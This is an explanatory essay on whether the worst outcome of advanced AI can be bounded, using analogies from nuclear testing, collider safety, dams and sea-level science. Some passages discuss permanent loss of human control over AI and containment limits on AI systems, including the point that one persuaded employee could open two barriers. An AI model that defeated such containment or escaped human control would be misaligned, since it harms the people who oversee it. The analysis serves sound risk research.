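# Can the worst-case outcome of advanced AI be predicted?

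## What it would take to predict the worst case

Worst-case assessment means trying to estimate how bad the consequences of something could be, rather than how bad they will probably be. The worst case is the most harmful outcome possible, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Engineers assess worst cases for dams and nuclear reactors, and insurers for earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Researchers, governments and AI companies now try to do the same for artificial intelligence, where the harms under discussion include human extinction.

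The worst case differs from "risk" in its usual technical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives five common meanings, and the standard one in many disciplines is an expectation value, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of one death. Its worst case is a million deaths, and halving the probability would not change that.

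Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of tasks, and the stronger systems that may follow them. A prediction of its worst outcome therefore has to cover systems that nobody has built. In late 2026 the leading systems plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, often with little supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a shift from breakthroughs in single abilities toward abilities that arise when models, tools and environments are combined.

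### The outcomes under discussion

An outcome class is a broad kind of end state, such as human extinction, regardless of how it happens. Four classes come up repeatedly in discussions of AI.

A mass-casualty disaster kills thousands or millions of people but leaves humanity alive and in charge of its affairs. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples, including power grid failures, interference with air or sea transport, the design and release of new pathogens, and unauthorized control of weapons, including nuclear weapons. It also describes at length a scenario in which a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI system's help and contaminates twenty New York subway cars. In the scenario, 5,000 people ride in those cars before the city shuts the network down.

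Permanent loss of human control is harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus, even on whether people could regain control. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers events of maximal severity and permanence.

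Stix and colleagues use human extinction as their example of the strict degree, which treats extinction and permanent loss of control as one class of outcome. But people might live on for centuries, perhaps in some comfort, under systems that they could no longer correct or switch off. Stix and colleagues put such disempowerment outside their scope because it is so uncertain. It still belongs among the outcome classes because it could be permanent even if people survive.

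Extinction means the death of every human being. The remaining class consists of futures that some people consider worse than extinction, usually because they contain suffering on an enormous scale with no prospect of an end. The victims might be humans, animals or artificial minds capable of feeling. Whether such a future is worse than one with nobody in it depends on how one weighs suffering against existence, and no measurement will settle that. People who count only human deaths will rank extinction as the worst outcome, while those who give great weight to suffering may disagree, and may also doubt that there is any limit to how bad an outcome can be.

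### Naming, bounding and listing

A person who asks for the worst that AI could do might want the name of the worst class of outcome, a proven upper bound on the harm, or a list of every pathway (a particular chain of causes that leads to an outcome).

These tasks call for different knowledge. A patient who signs a consent form before surgery knows that death is the worst outcome listed, but may have no idea what could go wrong during the operation. Similarly, someone can name extinction as the worst class of outcome without being able to describe any way it could happen, though naming it does not establish that it is possible.

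An upper bound can also be set without listing every way things could go wrong. A reservoir that holds ten million cubic metres of water cannot release more than that, whether the dam fails because of an earthquake, a design fault, a bomb or something no engineer has considered. This limits the water released but does not by itself limit the harm, which depends on who lives downstream. Probabilities can have upper bounds too. A manufacturer might show that a valve sticks at most once in a thousand uses without showing how much damage a stuck valve would do.

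Listing every way things could go wrong is the most demanding task. A complete list, with the correct loss beside each entry, would also give the upper bound, which is the largest loss on the list. But an upper bound doesn't give the list. An engineer who knows how much water is in a reservoir can limit the estimate of the flood, but can't work out from that how the dam might fail. For AI, a group led by Toby Shevlane wrote in 2023 that it is difficult to anticipate all the plausible pathways to extreme risk. Carpenter and colleagues quote the remark and say that "difficult" should be "impossible". If they are right, nobody can make a full list, but an argument like the one about the reservoir would not need one. Whether any such argument exists for AI is a separate question.

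### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A scenario describes a pathway and the outcome it leads to. For example, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked insurers to price an imaginary attack in which a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carries radioactive caesium across the city. If the insurers agree that this attack is possible and agree on what it would cost, they know that the worst terrorist attack would cost at least that much. They can't conclude that it would cost no more, because the exercise covers only one bomb in one city.

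The arithmetic is simple. Say an analyst has three scenarios, all of them possible, with losses of 10, 50 and 300 in some unit. The maximum is 300. A colleague now thinks of a fourth. If its loss is 40, the maximum stays at 300, and if its loss is 2,000, the maximum becomes 2,000. No fourth entry, whatever its size, can bring the figure below 300. In symbols, with *L* for the set of listed losses and *x* for the new one:

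max(*L* ∪ {*x*}) = max(max *L*, *x*) ≥ max *L*

Adding a scenario to the list can raise or lower the estimate of typical harm, but it can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. For example, adding a loss of 40 to losses of 10, 50 and 300 lowers the mean from 120 to 100 and leaves the maximum at 300. The largest loss on a list of possible scenarios is therefore a lower bound on the worst case.

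The maximum of 300 can fall only if somebody removes an entry. If the analyst finds that the third scenario could not happen, the maximum drops to 50. Scientists ruled out a feared catastrophe in a similar way after 1969, when *Nature* printed a warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might grow at the expense of ordinary water and end life on the planet. They soon established that polywater did not exist.

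A scenario therefore raises the lower bound only if somebody shows that it is possible. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) explains why this requirement matters. He calls an argument that rests only on the claim that something *can* happen a "mere possibility argument", and he points out that people can produce such arguments without limit. For example, almost any action might set off a social conflict that ends in a war. Hansson doesn't dismiss all such arguments. If someone in an arms factory points a newly finished pistol at his own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good reason to stop him, even with no evidence that it is. But a possibility that applies equally to every option gives no guidance on which to choose.

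Showing that the worst case is no worse than 300 takes a different kind of reasoning, called an exclusion argument, which uses laws, limits or observations to show that a whole range of outcomes cannot happen. The reservoir example included one. A single possible scenario is enough to prove that *some* outcome reaches 300, but the claim that *no* outcome exceeds 300 covers the entire possibility space, meaning all outcomes and pathways that could occur, known and unknown. A thousand more scenarios with losses under 300 would not prove that claim unless someone could also show that nothing was missing from the list, which would itself be an exclusion argument about everything not on the list.

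### Kinds of not knowing

How much a list can achieve depends on what its makers don't know. The usual starting point is the distinction between risk and uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the loss becomes a production cost. Under uncertainty, people don't know the distribution, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. For example, a manufacturer may have to guess whether the public will want a new kind of product.

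The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp in practice than on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strictly known probabilities rarely occur outside textbook examples with coins and dice, and that treating a real decision as if its probabilities were known means choosing to simplify. This simplification works well for a fire insurer, which can spread its losses over thousands of buildings, but there is no similar way to spread the losses from an outcome that could happen to humanity only once.

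Knight's distinction mostly concerns outcomes that people can at least describe. But at the end of a list of what makes business uncertain, he adds that one should perhaps include events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Later writers studied such events as a separate subject.

Hansson uses the term "great uncertainty" for decisions in which people lack more than the probabilities and may not know all their options or all the possible consequences. His example is nanotechnology in 2005, when critics feared self-replicating machines and nobody could tell whether such machines would ever be feasible or what they would look like. His earlier article, *Decision making under great uncertainty*, separates four components: unclear options, unknown consequences, doubt about whether to rely on experts, and values too imprecise to decide by.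 AI raises all four, and the disagreement over whether extinction is the worst class of outcome falls under imprecise values.

"Deep uncertainty" is a related term from policy analysis. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of different results. Wider definitions add disagreement about which outcomes are possible. Planners face it when they must set the height of a sea wall while climate scientists disagree about how fast the sea will rise and whose model to trust. The two ideas overlap a good deal, but deep uncertainty emphasizes disagreement among experts more.

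Unawareness goes further than doubt or disagreement. The economist Burkhard Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines it as a lack of conception, whereas ordinary uncertainty is a lack of information. He gives the example of the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off each share but not whether it will come. The buyer has never thought of a lawsuit, though she has thought of an innovation that might add $20. She therefore thinks the shares could be worth $100 or $120 and takes $100 as the worst case, when the true worst case is $80. Estimating the chance of innovation more carefully would not correct her mistake, because she would still be leaving out the lawsuit.

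Carpenter and colleagues see this as the central problem with AI. They argue that analysts cannot even list all the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. By contrast, regulators assessing a new drug that might harm the liver already know what liver damage looks like, and mainly need to find out how often the drug will cause it. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst thing on record is the worst thing possible. An analyst would make this mistake by reporting 300 as the worst case in the example above, when it was only the largest loss so far.

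Predicting the worst case is even harder because the technology keeps changing. A static risk assessment covers a fixed list of scenarios once, and people then rely on it as the technology changes. For example, a company might test a chatbot, later let it send email and spend money, and still cite the old test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

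A list of the risks from advanced AI could be complete on the day it is made and incomplete a year later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that methods from relatively static, closed settings suit advanced AI poorly, because the systems can make new kinds of attack possible and shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Static assessments are sensible for many other things, such as bridges, where the steel and the traffic change slowly and in ways inspectors roughly understand. One remedy is to keep assessing, as car makers did with airbags. Laboratory tests before airbags' mass introduction around 1990 had included dummies of infants and pregnant women, but the bags still injured people, mostly slightly, until engineers studied real accidents and improved the design. For AI, however, designing capability assessments that remain valid while the systems change so fast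 is an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

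## How a worse outcome can be ruled out

An exclusion argument starts from something that a disaster would need, such as energy, material or a certain kind of event. The analyst then shows that the supply is too small, or that the same event has happened many times without a disaster. This rules out only disasters that depend on that thing. For example, the reservoir's limit does not apply to a fire at the dam's power station.

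Physicists have used arguments like this to dismiss fears that an experiment would destroy the world, and two of the best-known arguments seem to have held up.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would then heat the next layer of air and make that fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

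In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Edward Teller and two other Manhattan Project scientists argued that a nuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air's electrons lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if each newly heated layer gains energy faster than it loses it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that, at any temperature, the "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

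Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react whenever they touched. This gave each nucleus a target area about sixteen times the largest that experiments had found for neutrons striking nitrogen.

Even then the losses were larger than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the scientists called the "safety factor", shrank as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. In a larger volume of hot air, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light and passing energy to it.

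A factor of 1.6 is a small margin when the atmosphere is at risk, though the true margin was probably wider because the assumptions were pessimistic. The scientists thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. Their argument also covered only a fire that spreads without limit. They warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

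In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory returned to the problem and asked what it would take for a nuclear explosion to spread through the oceans. They found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they contain, and that even then it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to start the reaction. This margin of safety is much larger than the earlier one.

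### Black holes at the collider

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some theories suggested it might make microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one could swallow the Earth.

The first reply was that similar collisions happen in nature and the Earth has survived them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with more energy than the collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the collider's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. They expected each of the collider's two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its working life. By that count, the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the whole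 collider programme about a hundred thousand times.

Unlike the argument about the atmosphere, this one does not depend on knowing how the disaster would happen. If high-energy collisions could destroy a planet in a way no physicist had imagined, cosmic rays should have done it already.

But the argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything new it creates flies onward at great speed and may pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so some of what they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Even a fast black hole would stop in the Earth or the Sun if it had an electric charge, but a neutral one might not.

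Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They made three assumptions that they considered very unlikely: that the collider makes black holes, that these do not evaporate as Stephen Hawking predicted, and that they lose their charge. They then calculated how fast such a black hole would grow. The growth rate depends on the "crossover radius", the distance below which extra dimensions of space would make gravity stronger than usual. Wherever they were unsure of a value, they chose the pessimistic one, which gave the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible inside a dense star.

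If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), the black hole grows so slowly that the Sun would die before it consumed the Earth. If the radius is above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have produced black holes inside white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, and destroyed them, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. At least one of these arguments therefore covers any radius, and both cover a radius between 15 and 200 ångströms. If space-time has eight or more dimensions, growth inside the Earth would take around 100 billion years, and the solar system has about five billion left.

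Stars that could serve as evidence were hard to find. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider dispute, explains that although neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs, their magnetic fields could slow cosmic rays so much that the collisions would be weaker than the collider's. The argument ended up relying largely on eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field.

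### Limits that failed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the predicted maximum. Fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, and a Japanese fisherman on a nearby boat died.

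Lithium-7 appears not to explain why the Bravo forecast was wrong, although it is usually blamed. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers are supposed to have overlooked what lithium-7, the more common form in nature, would add to the explosion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give this account in *Probing the Improbable*, where they use Bravo as an example of a faulty model. But Bates and Chadwick (2024) report in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that modern Los Alamos computer codes show only a small contribution from lithium-7, and that an independent check at Livermore gave similar results. The data on lithium-7 were poor in 1954, and the accepted figure for one of its key reactions rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year, but correcting it would not have fixed the forecast. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault,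 perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

The 8-megaton figure was the top of a calculated range, and the calculations were wrong. A limit based on the total energy stored in the bomb's materials would have been safer, because it does not depend on predicting how much of the fuel burns. It would also have been higher and less useful for planning the test.

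Early nuclear regulators relied more openly on judgement. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission assessed reactors against a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts considered plausible. For a water-cooled reactor, this was typically the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. The Commission accepted a plant if its containment building and distance from towns were enough to protect the public from that accident. Worse accidents were physically possible, but the experts had judged them too unlikely to count.

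By the later 1960s, reactors had become so large that a melting core might break through the containment, and the old assumption that it would hold was hard to defend. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, instead traced many sequences of failures and estimated the probability of each. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break did. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open, which operators misread. Regulators came to rely more on probabilistic analysis, though they kept the older design accidents alongside it. Probabilistic analysis could show which failures mattered most, but it did not supply an upper bound, and it could include only the sequences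 that analysts had thought of.

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed the dams whose failure would be most dangerous to withstand the "probable maximum precipitation", officially the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible at a given place over a given time. To estimate it, they take the largest storms on record, calculate how much rain they would have dropped on the area that drains into the dam, and scale up that amount to match the most humid air that might occur there.

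The largest storms on record provide little basis for estimating a physical maximum for rainfall. In July 1942, a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours, as measured with a mason jar. Estimates of maximum rainfall for much of the eastern United States still depend heavily on how far from Smethport engineers think that storm could have occurred. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that real storms have exceeded the estimates.

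The committee recommended defining the figure as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period, instead of as a maximum. The current estimates correspond very roughly to annual probabilities between one in ten thousand and one in ten million, and someone would have to choose a standard from that range. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so a standard of one in ten thousand for all of them would mean about two catastrophic failures a year. The National Academies acknowledge that the old standard worked well in practice, but it worked as a generous safety margin, which people had mistaken for a physical limit on rainfall.

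A storm cannot drop more water than the Earth has, but that limit is too high to help anyone design a spillway. A useful bound has to be both true and low enough to affect a decision. Many bounds on AI that are easy to prove are also too high to be useful.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful exclusion argument might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that when a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, this is really the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is

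P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is right, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose that the report gives P(X|A) = 10⁻⁹, that one argument of this quality in a thousand has a serious flaw, so P(not A) = 10⁻³, and that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if the argument were flawed, say P(X|not A) = 10⁻³. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

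The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Making the report's figure smaller would barely change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a collider disaster. If we replace 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula, the answer is still about one in a million. Calling the catastrophe impossible doesn't help either, because that only sets P(X|A) to zero and leaves the second term unchanged.

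More than one argument in a thousand may be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. They divide the possible errors into three groups. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

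The safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC at Brookhaven, also had a flaw. Physicists had relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived cosmic ray collisions. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people whose planet happened to survive could consider the question, and they would see the same reassuring record. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

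The corrected limit was lower than the one in the original analysis, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. This bears on P(X|not A), the weakest part of the formula. A safety report can contain a mistake and still be right that the collider is safe. Someone who already finds the feared mechanism far-fetched can reasonably choose a value much lower than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they reply that a low value also needs an argument, and that the collider's safety reports had not supplied one.

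They also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause that outcome, and the two possibilities cancel out. This resembles Hansson's objection to mere possibility arguments.

A second argument can reduce the estimated risk considerably if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls from about 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Giddings and Mangano did something like this. If black holes evaporate, there is no danger. If they don't, they probably keep their charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun, which have come to no harm. If they also lose their charge, the survival of white dwarfs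 shows that they grow too slowly to matter. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together, in which case multiplying their chances of being flawed underestimates the risk.

### Looking for a limit on AI

Physical laws apply to AI systems as much as to bombs. No AI can create energy or send a signal faster than light, but human extinction is possible well within these limits. It need not take much energy if the cause can spread by itself, as a pathogen does, or if people have already built the weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, counts about 12,500 nuclear warheads worldwide, although he considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

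The atmosphere calculation worked because the feared disaster had one mechanism and the scientists could compare two rates. AI could cause disaster through several mechanisms, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three broad pathways to global catastrophe. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, it might advance dangerous sciences faster than anyone can govern them, or people might lose control of a system that plans better than they do. An argument that ruled out one of these would not rule out the others. RAND's researchers have done physical calculations for some extinction scenarios, but the results apply only to those scenarios.

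A natural experiment would be better, because it could cover mechanisms nobody has thought of. Humanity's long survival is one candidate. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the record of the genus *Homo* to put the annual probability of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000. The researcher Seth Baum cautions that modern civilisation has weaknesses earlier humans did not have. The record also covers only natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, because no earlier humans lived alongside advanced AI.

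The record of AI systems already in use is more relevant. More than a billion people use them, and nothing close to extinction has happened, which is good evidence about those systems, used in those ways. But the cosmic-ray argument was convincing because nature had already produced collisions more energetic than the collider's. Physicists could not have used it if each new collider had exceeded the energy of every cosmic ray that ever struck the Earth. AI is in that position, because developers keep building systems more capable than any in the record.

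The remaining candidate is a limit on resources, but the energy an AI system uses does not limit the harm it can set off elsewhere. A person who opens a floodgate uses far less energy than the water releases. Someone could add up the chips and electricity that all the world's data centres use, but to get a limit on harm, they would also have to include every machine, stockpile and person that the system could influence.

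None of this makes extinction likely. People live in so many different environments that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone, everywhere, and leave the survivors unable to recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many leading researchers consider extinction from AI highly unlikely. These are reasons to assign extinction a lower probability, but they don't show that it cannot happen. Experts also don't agree that the probability is low. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that he cites, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

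The formula from Ord and colleagues therefore matters less for AI than for colliders. It makes a large difference only when someone argues that a probability is tiny, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If someone's estimate is 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed hardly changes it. The bigger difficulty for AI is that the starting estimate is a judgement and isn't based on a calculation like Giddings and Mangano's.

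### Whether extinction is a ceiling

If we measure harm by the number of people killed, it has an upper bound of a little over eight billion, the number of people alive. This bound covers every pathway, including unknown ones, and requires no knowledge of AI. But it is nearly useless because it doesn't show whether extinction, the worst outcome on this measure, can happen.

The upper limit on how bad an outcome can be also depends on whether future generations count. Ord and colleagues treat the destruction of the Earth as *at least* as bad as the deaths of everyone alive (6.5 billion people when they wrote), because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If those generations count, the loss from extinction could be many times larger, but extinction might still be the worst outcome because it removes the whole human future.

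If harm includes suffering, extinction does not set a maximum on harm, because it ends human suffering. A rough measure of suffering multiplies the number of minds that suffer by how long and how badly they suffer. Ten billion people in misery for a thousand years would endure 10¹³ person-years of misery, and another thousand years would double the total. If artificial minds can suffer, the number of victims could also be much larger than the human population.

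Physics presumably still limits how bad an outcome can be, because minds need energy and the reachable supply is finite. But that limit is too high to guide a decision, so people who give great weight to suffering have no practical upper bound.

### Limits on part of the problem

The case for bounds is much stronger when they apply to one system in one setting, because even a very intelligent system needs materials. A laboratory with only ten grams of ingredients cannot turn them into a kilogram of poison, however good its plan. A group without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a nuclear weapon, no matter who or what advises it. A more intelligent system may find a way to obtain the material, but the weapon still requires it, so guards and inspectors can watch the supply without predicting every plan that would use it.

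Limits on access can also rule out some outcomes. An AI system that can spend $500 from a company account cannot spend $5,000 from it, provided the bank enforces the limit. A system with no network connection cannot attack a power grid directly, and one whose only output is a list of molecules for chemists to read can cause harm only through the chemists. Limits on energy and time also help but are easier to get around. A robot with a small battery can do little work before it stops, but it can press a button that starts something larger. A program that runs for ten minutes can't supervise a year-long plan, but it can write instructions for someone who will.

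These bounds are useful in practice because an engineer can inspect the conditions they depend on. They also apply to harms that nobody has imagined, as long as those harms require the scarce resource. By contrast, a statistical bound from testing a single model limits only how often that model misbehaves.

Ord and colleagues' formula also applies here, with A now meaning that the restriction works. Suppose that a system could not cause a catastrophe while isolated, that the isolation has a 1% chance of failing, and that a failure would lead to catastrophe one time in a thousand. These illustrative numbers give a probability of catastrophe of one in 100,000, all of it from the chance that the isolation fails. A second, independent barrier with the same 1% chance of failing would reduce this to one in ten million. But if the same employee can open both barriers, they are not independent, and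 persuading that one person might defeat both.

Partial bounds also do not amount to a bound on advanced AI as a whole. Even if one isolated system cannot obtain plutonium, a different system that a careless company has connected to the internet might, as might many systems acting together. To establish a worldwide limit, someone would have to know that every sufficiently capable system was under such restrictions and that the restrictions covered every pathway to serious harm. Engineers would also have to recheck the limit on any single system after each change.

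## How a catastrophe is shown to be possible

A scenario shows that the worst case is at least that bad only if the scenario could really happen, so people who disagree about the worst case often disagree about what "could" means. A detailed description is weak evidence that something is possible, because novelists can describe time travel in detail too. An actual example would be proof, but people need to judge whether extinction is possible before it happens.

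"Could" also has two meanings. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz separates outcomes consistent with what people know from outcomes that somebody is able to bring about. For example, the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy could be even, as far as anyone knows, but nobody can make it even. Likewise, nothing in science guarantees that humanity will survive, but it doesn't follow that an AI system would be able to cause its extinction.

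### Betz's dilemma

Climate scientists face this problem when they tell planners how far the sea could rise. They often lack reliable probabilities for extreme outcomes, so they have to say which outcomes are possible and which are not. In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) argues that the usual ways of doing this lead to a dilemma.

Under a strict rule, scientists accept an outcome as possible only after showing that it is consistent with what they know. Under a permissive rule, they accept every outcome that nobody has shown to be inconsistent with what they know. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, calls the strict rule "modal inductivism" and the permissive one "modal falsificationism" ("modal" refers to possibility and necessity).

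The strict rule can miss the worst case. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, took its range of possible sea levels entirely from climate models. Scientists knew that those models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. A planner who took the top of that range as the worst case would therefore have left out any rise caused by that melting. Betz calls this mistake the "verificationist fallacy", which means treating an outcome as impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. The panel later added upper bounds to its model projections.

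The permissive rule has the opposite fault. Any outcome that nobody has studied is automatically on the list, so the list gets longer the less people know about a subject. Betz still considered this rule the sounder of the two in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), where he argued that the IPCC's method was unfit for scientific policy advice. The permissive rule would exclude very little for AI, because nobody knows enough about future systems to refute most claims about them.

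As the climate scientist Judith Curry explains, a strict rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an outcome is possible, while a permissive rule puts it on whoever denies it. The choice of rule can therefore decide an argument before anyone has looked at the evidence. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), Betz cites Hansson's point that where people draw the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as the decision rule they apply afterwards.

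Betz proposes more than one category of possibility. A possibility is "verified" if somebody has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge, which does not mean that it will happen. It is "unverified" if somebody has described it but nobody has shown it to be possible or impossible. A report on sea level could then give the worst verified outcome as a lower bound on the worst case and list the worse, unverified outcomes separately. Curry thinks the unverified outcomes may be the most informative for managing risk.

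This removes the need to choose one rule, but it leaves a planner with two worst cases and no guidance on how much to spend on the unverified one. Betz acknowledges that his scheme makes it doubtful whether the standard rules of rational decision-making apply.

Experts do not always agree about which category an outcome belongs in. Curry describes a survey that asked 90 sea-level experts, in effect, how large a rise this century would have only a 17% chance of being exceeded under strong warming. The overall result was similar to the IPCC's figure of around one metre, but six experts gave more than 2.5 metres and one gave more than six metres. Curry proposes calling an outcome "borderline impossible" when experts seriously dispute whether it fits existing knowledge, and allowing at most one such assumption in a "plausible worst case". A scenario that needs several is harder to defend, unless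 the assumptions make one another more likely.

### Collapsing ice cliffs

A dispute about Antarctica shows how scientists assess whether a catastrophe is possible. Shelves of floating ice help hold back the ice that rests on land. If warming destroys a shelf, the loss may expose an ice cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight, exposing another cliff behind it, and so on. Scientists call this chain reaction "marine ice cliff instability".

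In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard used a computer model that included the chain reaction of collapsing ice cliffs and concluded that Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, a philosophical study of the dispute, reports that estimates that left out the collapsing cliffs had gone no higher than 0.45 metres (Katzav 2023). DeConto and Pollard offered their result as one of the "possible envelopes of behaviour", not as a prediction.

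Other scientists then questioned whether DeConto and Pollard had shown even that. The pair had assumed that an ice cliff more than about 90 metres high would collapse. In 2019 Clerc and colleagues pointed out that this figure came from studies of cliffs that were already exposed. When an ice shelf breaks up slowly, the ice behind it has time to flow and adjust. Observations of an earlier collapse suggested that a shelf might take days or weeks to break up, and at that speed only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would fail. In a 2020 study, a group that included DeConto and Pollard could "neither confirm nor exclude" the chain reaction as a main cause of ice loss.

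Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that DeConto and colleagues also lowered their projection of sea-level rise in 2021, to less than 40 centimetres by 2100 under high emissions, after adding more factors to their simulations, but DeConto remains convinced that the mechanism is sound. Nobody has observed the chain reaction, and earlier projections of it had all come from a single model. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable* (2024), Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to simulate the loss of the floating ice in one vulnerable region. Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* reports that Thwaites, a glacier 75 miles wide, is unlikely to collapse rapidly this century in the way the theory predicts.

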